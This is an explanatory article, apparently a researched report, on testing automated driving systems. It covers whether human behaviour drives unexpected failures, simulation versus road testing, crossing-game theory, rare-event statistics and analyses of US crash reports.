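# Testing self-driving cars with people present: is human behaviour the main source of unexpected failures?

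## The argument and the places where self-driving cars are tested

A self-driving car can complete a journey with no human driver, at least under certain conditions. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving. Its operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the developer designed that system. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs the best-known service. In February 2026, its chief safety officer reported to a US Senate committee that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas, with nobody behind the wheel (Peña, 2026, *Written Testimony*). By September, Waymo (2026) reported a total of 270 million autonomous miles.

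Developers test self-driving cars extensively before letting them drive alone, but the cars still go wrong afterwards in ways that none of the tests had shown. Some engineers and researchers attribute these failures mainly to people. They argue that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers do things that no tester thought to include, so a test without real people will miss the failures that matter. This is important in practice because the cheapest and safest tests involve no people, while the test that involves the most people takes place among a public that never agreed to take part.

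### How an automated driving system drives

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes how self-driving software is usually divided. Perception software finds objects and road layout in the sensor data, localization software works out where the car is, planning software chooses a path, and control software turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Another step, prediction, comes between perception and planning and forecasts where everyone else will be a few seconds from now. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said in a talk at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, that prediction is needed because a car that drives by "where everybody is right now" will get into trouble.

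Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb beside a marked crossing as a car approaches. The car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) all detect her, and the perception software correctly labels her as a pedestrian standing still, a metre from the lane. The prediction software must then estimate how likely each of at least two outcomes is, including that she waits and that she steps out. If it rates waiting as much more likely, the planner keeps the car's speed up. If she then steps out, the resulting emergency began with a wrong prediction about a person, although every sensor worked. Her choice may also depend on the car, since a pedestrian who sees it slow down may take that as an invitation to cross. This kind of encounter, in which the car and a road user affect each other's behaviour, is called an interaction.

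Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, tested whether Waymo's cars in San Francisco would yield to him by taking one step from the kerb into a marked crossing and waiting. Ionescu (2024) reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that they drove on more than a dozen times. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, along with the speed and closeness of other vehicles. Fowler answered that Californian law requires a car to stop for anyone in a crossing. One could therefore record the same event as a bad prediction about an ambiguous pedestrian or as a design that gave too much weight to prediction where a rule should have applied. Anyone counting how many failures "people cause" has to make that choice repeatedly.

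Newer designs make the choice harder. In an end-to-end system, a single learned model turns sensor data into driving commands, with no separate forecast that an engineer could inspect afterwards. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on such systems, and that Waymo considers this a risk. Waymo's own system also consists largely of learned models, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes explicit objects and road elements inside it, predictions of other road users' behaviour, and a separate layer that checks each proposed path before the car follows it. A slower model that combines vision and language supplies hints about scenes that need interpretation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a police officer directing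 traffic by hand at a collision site.

### Four test settings

Developers test in simulation, on closed courses, on public roads with a trained person in the car, and in driverless service. The settings differ most in who or what plays the other road users. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) rank settings by how much control the tester has, from simulation with the most, through closed courses, to public roads with the least. Testers have less control as real people become involved, which is much of why the choice of setting is contentious.

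In simulation, software controls every other road user. The simplest kind is a scripted agent, whose movements the tester fixes in advance, often by replaying a recording of real traffic. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, because the surrounding traffic moves but is "completely indifferent to your actions". A reactive agent instead responds to the car according to a model of human behaviour, so that if the car brakes, the simulated driver behind it brakes too. The difference also appears in formal definitions. Li and colleagues write a test case as (*q*₀, *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ), where *q*₀ is the starting state of the tested car and *s*₀ to *s*ₙ are the successive states of everything else that moves. The car's response is the sequence *q*₀ to *q*ₙ. This notation treats the other road users entirely as an input, so whether a pedestrian steps out at the fourth step does not depend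 on what the car did at the third.

Any simulation also has a reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the same situation on a real road. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways this gap can make test results misleading. The simulation can be easier than real driving, so that real failures never appear and engineers gain false confidence. It can also produce failures of its own, and these false alarms lead engineers to spend time on defects the car does not have.

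A closed-course test runs a real vehicle, with real brakes, tyres and sensors, on a site closed to the public. Dummies, robots or staff following instructions play the other road users. A dummy can reproduce a pedestrian's outline and path, but not her choices. Developers also use these sites to check their simulators. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) mentions comparing simulated hard braking with the actual car's response to the same braking profile.

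Public-road testing exposes the ADS to real road users behaving as they please, with a safety operator in the vehicle, a trained person who must take over when the ADS errs. But when the operator takes over, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. In 2020, Waymo addressed this by simulating the seconds after the takeover as if the ADS had stayed in control, a method Webb and colleagues call counterfactual simulation. This requires a model of how the people nearby would have reacted, and Webb and colleagues concede "a fair degree of uncertainty" about such models, and more for pedestrians and cyclists. So even when a test takes place among the real public, the assessment of its most dangerous seconds can depend on simulated people.

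The last setting is a driverless service under monitoring. No one in the car can take over. Staff elsewhere can offer remote assistance, which means they advise the car but do not steer it directly. This setting reveals failures as any other test does, although a company would call it operation rather than testing, and regulators now treat it as a source of evidence. The first global rules for such vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

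Some set-ups fit more than one of these categories. Kaiser, Groß and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists*, linked a real automated shuttle bus to a real cyclist pedalling a stationary bicycle. The cyclist saw the bus in a virtual scene, and the bus received the cyclist's gestures through its camera input, so the two could respond to each other without either hurting the other. To validate the set-up, they compared the bus's path in it with its path on a proving ground. This checks the vehicle's behaviour more than whether a person pedalling indoors behaves as she would in traffic.

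### Three claims inside one argument

The argument for testing with people runs together three claims that call for different evidence:

1. Human behaviour causes most of the unexpected failures of self-driving cars.
2. Tests without real people systematically miss those failures.
3. Therefore people must be present in tests.

Even if people are not the main source of unexpected failures, tests without them could still miss important ones. If people caused only a fifth of unexpected failures, but tests without people missed all of those, the case for involving people would still be strong. The reverse is also possible, since people might cause most failures and good reactive agents might reproduce nearly all of them. Some interaction failures also involve no people. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a method for generating simulated encounters between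 automated cars to find behaviour that arises only when they interact.

An unexpected failure is an event inside the operating domain in which the ADS causes or fails to avoid a collision, breaks a traffic rule or blocks the road. It must also be one that the developer's earlier tests had not revealed and that a competent human driver in the car's place could have avoided. The failure can have any cause, so a software fault on an empty street can qualify, as can misreading a cyclist. Outsiders will often have to guess what earlier tests had revealed, since developers publish little of that information.

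The condition about avoidability affects the count most. Google's cars had about 25 accidents in more than two million test miles during Urmson's years at the company. Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?* reports his summary of the typical accident, in which the car stops and a human driver runs into it. Human behaviour caused those crashes, but they are not evidence of an ADS failure unless the stop was needless or abrupt. Counting them anyway would settle the claim about causes simply through the choice of what to count.

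A test can also fail a car for not escaping a situation that it could not physically have handled, which Li and colleagues call a "false rejection". Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a way to exclude such situations. For a car cutting in ahead, they calculate the minimum deceleration that would prevent a collision and compare it with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins. (If braking is instant and the other car holds its speed, the minimum deceleration is *v*²/2*d*, for a closing speed *v* and a gap *d*.) They classify cases that require harder braking than any observed in people as "infeasible" and leave them out of the test.

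Whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on the moment from which it is judged. Suppose the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 25 miles an hour it stops in about 14.5 metres, so if the woman at the kerb steps out 10 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. From 15 miles an hour it stops in under 7 metres, so a driver who had seen her hesitating and slowed to that speed beforehand would have avoided hitting her. Liu and colleagues allow for this by assessing whether a car exposes itself to danger as well as how it reacts once danger arises. The same question arises in real collisions. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an ADS-equipped car that was travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked, and still struck a student who had crossed quickly between stopped vehicles.

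The claim that people must be present is ambiguous, because "people present" can refer to at least four groups. The first is members of the public, who behave freely and have not consented. The second is test participants recruited to drive, walk or ride, who have consented and can choose how to act but know they are in a study. The third is staff acting a part on a closed course. Their bodies are real but their behaviour is scripted, so they test the car's sensors better than its forecasts of human behaviour. The fourth is people inside the car, whose presence may make a test less informative. Waymo argues that an ADS matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because driverless operation reveals situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". This argument supports testing with people around the car but no driver in it, and it favours Waymo, which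 has the most driverless miles.

### Who argues for it and against it

Urmson, who later co-founded the self-driving company Aurora, has argued for road testing for years. In 2016 he showed a conference videos of what Google's cars had encountered, including people hopping over each other across a street in a live version of the arcade game Frogger. According to Fortune (2016), the car recognised them as people and stopped, so the story shows how strangely road users can behave but is not an example of failure. At a US government panel in June 2020 he described a loop in which developers record real traffic from human-driven test vehicles, run the recordings through simulators many times to amplify the awkward moments, then send the software back to the road to validate it. Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*, a commentary sympathetic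 to light regulation, reports his view that this is far more efficient than using simulators and closed courses alone. Chris Gerdes of Stanford University added on the same panel that developers would not know how wrong their models are without public-road validation.

Urmson does not hold the strongest version of this view. He told the podcast behind Masters of Scale's *When to build the company before the product* that road driving alone would never yield enough data to be convinced the system was safe, so Aurora invested heavily in simulation. Aurora's *Virtual testing* describes engineers taking a pedestrian's walking speed from a road recording and varying the number of pedestrians at a virtual crossing. This approach uses real people for the source recordings and the final check, but most of the testing in between happens without them.

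*Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that models of drivers handle the uncertainty of human behaviour poorly, and that dangerous experiments cannot be run on real roads. It proposes connecting human drivers to a virtual copy of traffic.

The opposing case starts from the rarity of serious incidents. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road, and that software changes can require new evidence. Li and colleagues accept that driving in ordinary traffic is necessary but find it a poor way to cover rare, complex incidents. The alternative is to construct critical scenarios, short situations built to expose a defect, and run them in simulation or on a closed course. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated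 Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each candidate software release through such scenarios in simulation and measures collisions and serious injuries against fixed criteria. The scenarios draw on human behaviour from crash databases and recordings of everyday driving, but no human is present during the tests.

Li and colleagues themselves document a weakness in constructed scenarios. Most of the eight open autopilots they examined did not consistently pass easier versions of hard tests they had passed, although testers tend to assume that a system will. A pass in an extreme case therefore guarantees less than it appears to. Liu and colleagues give another reason to doubt testing that relies on extreme cases, citing a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. That figure also weakens the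 case for blaming failures on people's bizarre behaviour.

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must support their safety case with simulation, track testing and real-world trials. People disagree about how much real-world testing should take place before there is detailed safety regulation. The Center for Auto Safety, an American advocacy group, has opposed testing prototypes on public roads without such regulation.

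## Why people are harder to test against than objects

A branch lying in the road stays where it is whatever the approaching car does, so a tester can drive the car at one fifty times on a track and expect the result to hold on any street with a similar branch. A pedestrian at the kerb watches the car, and what she does depends partly on what it does. The theoretical case for testing with people starts from that difference. Two further arguments are that people change their habits as they get used to the cars, and that much of what they do is too rare for anyone to plan a test around, though the rarity argument has little to do with people in particular.

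### What a script leaves out

One might think that scripted pedestrians cannot cover everything a reacting one might do. In principle they can. Take a crossing where the woman at the kerb either moves or stands still at each of five moments. That makes 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences, and a tester with 32 scripts has all of them. However cleverly she responds to the car, what she ends up doing is on the list. (This assumes that the car does the same thing whenever it meets the same sequence. Liu and colleagues point out that systems built on deep learning do not always do so, and they ran each of their own test cases three times for that reason.)

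The 32 scripts do not show how often each sequence happens, because that depends on the car. Many people will step out at the second moment if it slows early, but few will if it holds its speed. Real crossings allow far too many sequences to run them all, so testers have to choose, and recordings of ordinary traffic are the natural guide to which are common. But the people in most of those recordings were dealing with human drivers. If they would have acted differently around an ADS, the tester has chosen or weighted the scripts wrongly.

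The same applies to drivers. Braking hard may be the right response to a car that cuts in, but it may also cause the driver behind to rear-end the ADS. Liu and colleagues want assessments to cover such secondary collisions, along with risky habits such as lingering in another driver's blind spot. A replayed recording cannot show either effect. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, add that the simple driver models researchers often use instead are known to misrepresent how people drive.

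### A crossing game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, allows a rough calculation of how large the difference could be. Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing together, and each must go or wait without knowing what the other will do. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes loses nothing and the one that waits loses 1 for the short delay. If both wait, each loses 2. If both go, they collide and each loses 99. The table lists the pedestrian's loss first and the car's second.

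| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | 99, 99 | 0, 1 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing its own alone. Two equilibria are obvious: the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the reverse. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side goes with some probability *p*. For the pedestrian to be willing to do either, both choices must cost her the same on average. Going costs 99*p*, since she pays only if the car goes too. Waiting costs 1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*. Setting the two equal gives

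*p* = 2/(99 + 1) = 0.02.

The car faces the same trade-off as she does, so it also goes 2% of the time. Both wait in about 96% of encounters, and they collide in one of every 2,500.

If the pedestrian knows that the car always yields, she loses 0 by going and 2 by waiting, so she should always go. Going is still the better choice as long as she thinks the chance that the car will go is below 2%. She should always go if she puts that chance at 1% and always wait if she puts it at 3%, so a small change in the car, or only in her opinion of it, can reverse what she does.

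This is a serious problem for a test built on past data. Pedestrians in the old recordings step out in 2% of encounters, but around the new car they step out every time. Suppose the new car has a fault that makes it miss one in 10,000 of the people who step out. Using the recorded rate, the developer would expect one collision in 500,000 encounters, but the actual rate would be one in 10,000. The developer may have measured the fault perfectly and still underestimate the risk by a factor of fifty. A pedestrian who knew about the fault would still step out, because it adds only about 0.01 to her expected loss from doing so.

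Millard-Ball (2018) published a more careful version of this game in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. He applied game theory to yielding at crossings and concluded that pedestrians will be able to "behave with impunity" because automated cars will avoid risk. *Dear Reader* quotes him as saying that pedestrians are "much better at playing chicken than computers". In his model, pedestrians give way to conventional cars but assert their right to cross in front of self-driving ones. He explained in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that they know no drunk or distracted driver will be in control and that the car will follow the law.

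Millard-Ball (2016) was concerned mostly with gridlock rather than crashes. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a piece for general readers, he imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. The crossing game shows how this could happen. A car that yields to a single pedestrian loses 1, compared with an average loss of 1.98 in the mixed equilibrium. With a steady stream of pedestrians, the car loses 1 each time it yields and may never get across.

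*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) quantifies a similar encounter with a cyclist. Facing a human driver, the cyclist rides on in about 6% of encounters and the driver goes in about 3%. Facing an automated car, the cyclist always rides on, because stopping is the car's best choice whatever the cyclist does. The paper then simulates traffic with a growing share of automated cars, and collisions become less frequent at a rate that depends on the values assigned to each outcome. The theory therefore predicts both bolder road users and fewer collisions, provided the car does stop. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This figure is consistent with pedestrians having grown bolder or not having changed at all.

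### What the game leaves out

The penalty for a collision is the least realistic number in the game, since being hit by a car is far more than 99 times as bad as a short wait. If it is a million times as bad, each side goes in about two of every million encounters in the mixed equilibrium, and the pedestrian's threshold drops to the same level. She should then step out only if she is almost certain the car will yield. The jump in her behaviour would be larger than before, but much less likely to happen if she takes the danger seriously. Children, drunk people and people looking at their phones may not weigh the danger this way.

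In the mixed equilibrium, each side's probability of going depends on the *other* side's payoffs, because it must leave the other side indifferent between going and stopping. If a collision becomes worse for the car alone, the pedestrian therefore goes less often, contrary to what most people would guess. In this game, pedestrians become bold when they know the car will yield regardless, not merely because it is cautious. The cyclist paper gets that result by choosing payoffs that make stopping always best for the car, and a developer could get it by writing a rule that the car always yields. Real cars may have neither those payoffs nor that rule. In 2024, Waymos did not always yield to pedestrians in San Francisco, as Fowler found at his crossing.

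She must also be able to tell which cars are automated. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that Millard-Ball's argument depends on this, and that uncertainty may keep people waiting while automated cars are still rare. Suppose human drivers go first in 10% of encounters and automated cars never do. If she cannot tell them apart, the chance that the next car goes first falls below 2% only when more than 80% of all cars are automated. The cyclist paper assumes that automated cars will look different. Waymo's cars currently do because of their roof-mounted sensors, but future automated cars may not.

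Finally, in this model the car and the pedestrian each choose once, at the same moment and without signals. On a real street, the car slows a little, the pedestrian leans forward, and each responds to the other. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a review, describes a leader-follower game in which one side acts first and the pedestrian can also step around the car. The order of moves matters a good deal, because if the car visibly commits to going, the pedestrian's best response is to wait.

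### Getting used to the cars

Unlike the pedestrian in the game, a real pedestrian has to learn how the car behaves. Researchers use the term "behavioural adaptation" for the resulting change in conduct, and a simple model of learning shows why a short test might miss it.

Suppose she begins with no idea how often the car goes first. Under a standard rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after *n* encounters in which the car yielded, the chance that it will go first next time is 1/(*n* + 2). With the loss from a collision set at 99, she changes her behaviour when that chance drops below 0.02, after 49 encounters. If she meets one such car a day, she waits for seven weeks and then starts stepping out. A trial that ended in the sixth week would have recorded her treating automated cars just like any others.

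These numbers are only illustrative, and with the more realistic figure for the harm of a collision, she would need half a million encounters. Nobody has that many, so a careful person would have to learn mostly from the cars' reputation. People's habits could then change across a city after a news story or a popular video, even if the cars stayed the same.

Adaptation may also reduce collisions. Drivers who learn that an ADS always stops fully at a stop sign may leave more room behind it, which would make collisions from behind rarer over time. Either way, the theory predicts that the first months in a city are a poor guide to later ones. Testing this would mean following the same people for weeks on streets where they regularly encounter the cars. Most laboratory studies are far shorter. Scarì and colleagues describe one of the most comprehensive evaluations of a controller designed to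 interact with human drivers, in which each of 24 participants encountered it three times.

### The freezing robot

A car that always gives way may never get anywhere. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) analysed it for robots moving through crowds. The robot's planner predicts where each person will be, treats those areas as closed, and looks for a path through the rest. Once the crowd is complex enough, every path looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves, even though people walk through such crowds every day.

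Uncertainty about how people will move seems the likely cause of the difficulty. If the planner knows a pedestrian's walking speed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, her position is uncertain by 0.3 metres after one second and by 1.5 metres after five. The stretch that contains her with 95% probability is by then about six metres long, and a few such stretches will block a street. Engineers therefore tried to forecast each person's movement more accurately or to limit how much uncertainty the planner would consider.

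Trautman and Krause argued that neither remedy addresses the cause. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even when it predicts everyone's path exactly. In one example, a group walks towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. Their forecast paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go all the way round them, even when they would have let it through. In one run, a robot hit a wall while moving out of people's way.

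The planner does not account for people making room. Trautman and Krause call this joint collision avoidance, in which everyone adjusts a little and opens a path that none of the individual forecasts included. A planner that predicts people's movements before choosing its own path cannot find this opening, because their movements depend on the path it chooses. Trautman and Krause's alternative predicts the paths of the robot and the people together, so that each path adjusts to the others, and the robot then follows the path predicted for it.

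Trautman tried this over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, among ordinary diners at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the most developed version did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that forecast each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this version. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

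Bumping into a slow robot among people fetching lunch does less harm than being hit by a car, and cars seldom meet crowds that dense. But a driver merging into heavy traffic also depends on gaps that open only once she begins to move over, and an ADS that waits for a gap to appear first may block the road. In a replayed recording, no one makes room, so a car that reasonably relies on a little cooperation will collide, while one that freezes will look careful. The replay can therefore rank the two designs in the wrong order. A car tuned to rely on cooperation can also be dangerous, because it will eventually meet someone who has not seen it.

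Crowds also cause problems that don't depend on how people react. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes robots losing track of their position because pedestrians hide the landmarks the robots navigate by, a fault that a crowd of dummies would reveal just as well.

In *Sequential Chicken*, one proposed solution to freezing, the car and the pedestrian play the crossing game repeatedly as they approach each other, each choosing at every step to slow down or carry on. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) explains that the best strategy for both is to yield with a probability that rises as they get closer but never reaches certainty. The small remaining chance that the car will not yield gives the pedestrian a reason to let it through sometimes, but a company would have great difficulty defending this strategy after an injury.

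Researchers have fitted the model to people playing it as a board game, walking it out in a laboratory, and meeting simulated vehicles in virtual reality. The key quantity is how much a person cares about avoiding a collision relative to saving time. Estimates have consistently been lower than one would expect in real life, perhaps because participants trust the experimenters to keep them safe. The 2026 paper, presented as a proof of concept, is the first to fit the model in real time to people facing a physical automated vehicle. If people are bolder in experiments than on the street, such experiments will tend to exaggerate how far pedestrians exploit a cautious car.

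### Rare events and the rule of three

The encounters that matter most are also very rare, which is the other part of the theoretical case. A short calculation shows how much driving it takes to learn about them by waiting for them to happen.

Suppose an event has a probability *F* of happening in any given mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without it is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If *n* miles have passed without the event, the largest *F* that one cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which this probability equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *F*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so

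*F* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a car drives 300 miles without a given event, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the event happens no more than once per 100 miles on average.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Showing that the cars' fatality rate was 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it existed, would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety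 through test driving alone.

Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has covered the smaller distance. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and Waymo (2026) reported a pace of more than 4 million miles a week that month. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million miles in early July and reached about 360 million by early December. Driving the 11 billion miles would take it more than fifty years.

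Passing 275 million miles can show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do only if there have been no deaths. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Waymo does not count fatal crashes separately but includes them in a category of serious injury or worse, because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result on deaths alone. The benchmark is also a poor match, since the 1.09 rate covers all vehicles on all American roads, while Waymo's published comparisons cover only city streets and leave out freeways. The distance is ample for more common events. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in injuries, and Waymo reports an 82% reduction in crashes that cause them.

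Software changes cause a deeper problem. The rule of three treats every mile as a trial of the same car, but Waymo's total runs across many software releases. Waymo pools them because dividing up the miles would weaken the statistics, and notes that recent miles make up a growing share. The pooled figure therefore limits only the average rate across those releases, weighted by distance. Suppose the current release had driven 4 million miles a week for eight weeks. Even with no deaths in those 32 million miles, the rule would only show that its fatality rate was below 9.4 per 100 million miles, nearly nine times the human rate.

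Some of the evidence from testing one software release carries over to the next, because a new release usually shares most of its behaviour with the last one and has passed the developer's own tests. How much carries over depends on what changed, which people outside the company can rarely judge. Even if the software never changed, the early test miles would become a less reliable guide to later ones as pedestrians got used to the cars.

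### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to events that testers have already thought of. Testers worry more about situations they have not thought of. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how common those are, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a log contains *N* observations, and *N*₁ types of situation appear in it exactly once, the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet in the log is roughly *N*₁/*N*.

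Suppose a developer has logged 10,000 unusual encounters and sorted them into types, and 150 of the types occur only once. An entry picked at random has a 1.5% chance of being one of those 150, which would have been new to anyone who had seen only the other 9,999 entries. Almost the same reasoning applies to the next encounter on the road, so its chance of being a new type is about 1.5%. If the cars have one unusual encounter every 1,000 miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week will meet a new type about 60 times a week.

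The estimate depends on how finely encounters are sorted. The category "person in costume" may have hundreds of entries, and "person dressed as a traffic cone" only one. The estimate also assumes that future encounters will come from the same mixture as past ones, which is false when the service enters a new city or people change their habits. And the car does not necessarily fail in a new situation. The live game of Frogger was presumably new to Google's car, but the car stopped for it.

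Still, a developer could use the method to test whether people are the main source of surprises. It would count how many of the 150 one-off types depended on what somebody did. If 120 did, people would account for four-fifths of the surprises still to come. The developer could also check for adaptation by using one year's log to estimate how many new types should appear the next year. If many more appeared, mostly in encounters with pedestrians, that would suggest that people had begun to act differently.

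### Rare things that are not people

The mathematics in the last two sections applies whether or not an event involves people. The rule of three gives the same answer for a flooded underpass, a fallen power cable or a man chasing a dog, as long as they are equally rare. A developer who wants to encounter all of them needs to drive many miles in many places and seasons. Public roads make that possible, but they are also full of people, so it is easy to attribute discoveries to the presence of people when they came from the distance driven.

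Some driverless car failures are mainly caused by the road. In November 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides across the country after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Other faults can be found without real people nearby. When Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic, it stopped unexpectedly and could not get through certain roundabouts. The developers, who had not known about the fault, fixed it.

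Rarity is therefore a reason to test cars in a wide range of situations. The difference between people and objects matters more once a tester has found a rare situation and wants to repeat it. Engineers can flood a test track to the same depth for each software release. They can also send a dummy into the road along the path a real pedestrian took, but the dummy only repeats what she did in front of a car running the old software. If the new release slows down earlier, she might step out sooner, wait, or wave the car on.

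## What crash reports show about who caused the collision

We cannot determine from theory how often people cause self-driving cars to fail. The largest relevant public record comes from the United States, where companies running automated cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Researchers have used these reports to work out who hit whom, and in most cases another driver hit the automated car. The reports only partly answer the separate question of whether people are the main source of the cars' failures.

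### What operators must report

NHTSA has required these reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers any crash on a public road if the ADS was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it. This window includes crashes in which the system handed back control just before impact. The company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow, or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It reports lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

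The order counts a car as involved, even if it touched nothing, when it contributes to a collision between others or somebody alleges that it did, for example by the way it braked.

If a crash causes less than $1,000 in damage, a company must still report it when its car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. The company no longer has to report such a crash when another driver hit its robotaxi, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Sidley. The share of reports in which somebody else hit the robotaxi should therefore have dropped after June 2025, even if nothing changed on the road.

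Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the narrative of what happened. An outsider looking for ADS failures would want all three. The order also does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

### From narratives to counts

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports by hand for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had often filed several reports for the same crash, so the records covered 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, during manual driving, or without a real crash (for instance, a parking gate coming down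 on a car), which left 736.

Most of the 736 crashes were trivial, and human drivers seldom report trivial crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes in ordinary traffic never reach the police. The researchers therefore read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its sides. They accepted an answer when two of the three agreed and discussed the rest. They judged 80 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, together 22% of the total. As a check, they looked at how often the records mentioned police involvement, and found it in 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the others.

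Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. Over about 50 million driverless miles it had 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The gap varied a good deal between cities.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
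|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure means very little because it is based on only two crashes. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate instead of 3% above it. The true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

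The smaller gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that it may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to police. The choice of streets probably matters too, because the IIHS figure for human drivers covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo weights its own human benchmark towards the streets its cars use and corrects for unreported crashes. This gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, against 1.27 in the IIHS data. The correction accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Waymo has either 76% or 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, depending on the benchmark and the period, since Waymo's data run later.

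The researchers' judgement of each car's role is better evidence of cause than any of these rates. They thought Waymo's car was the primary contributor in five of its 64 driverless crashes and possibly in another five.

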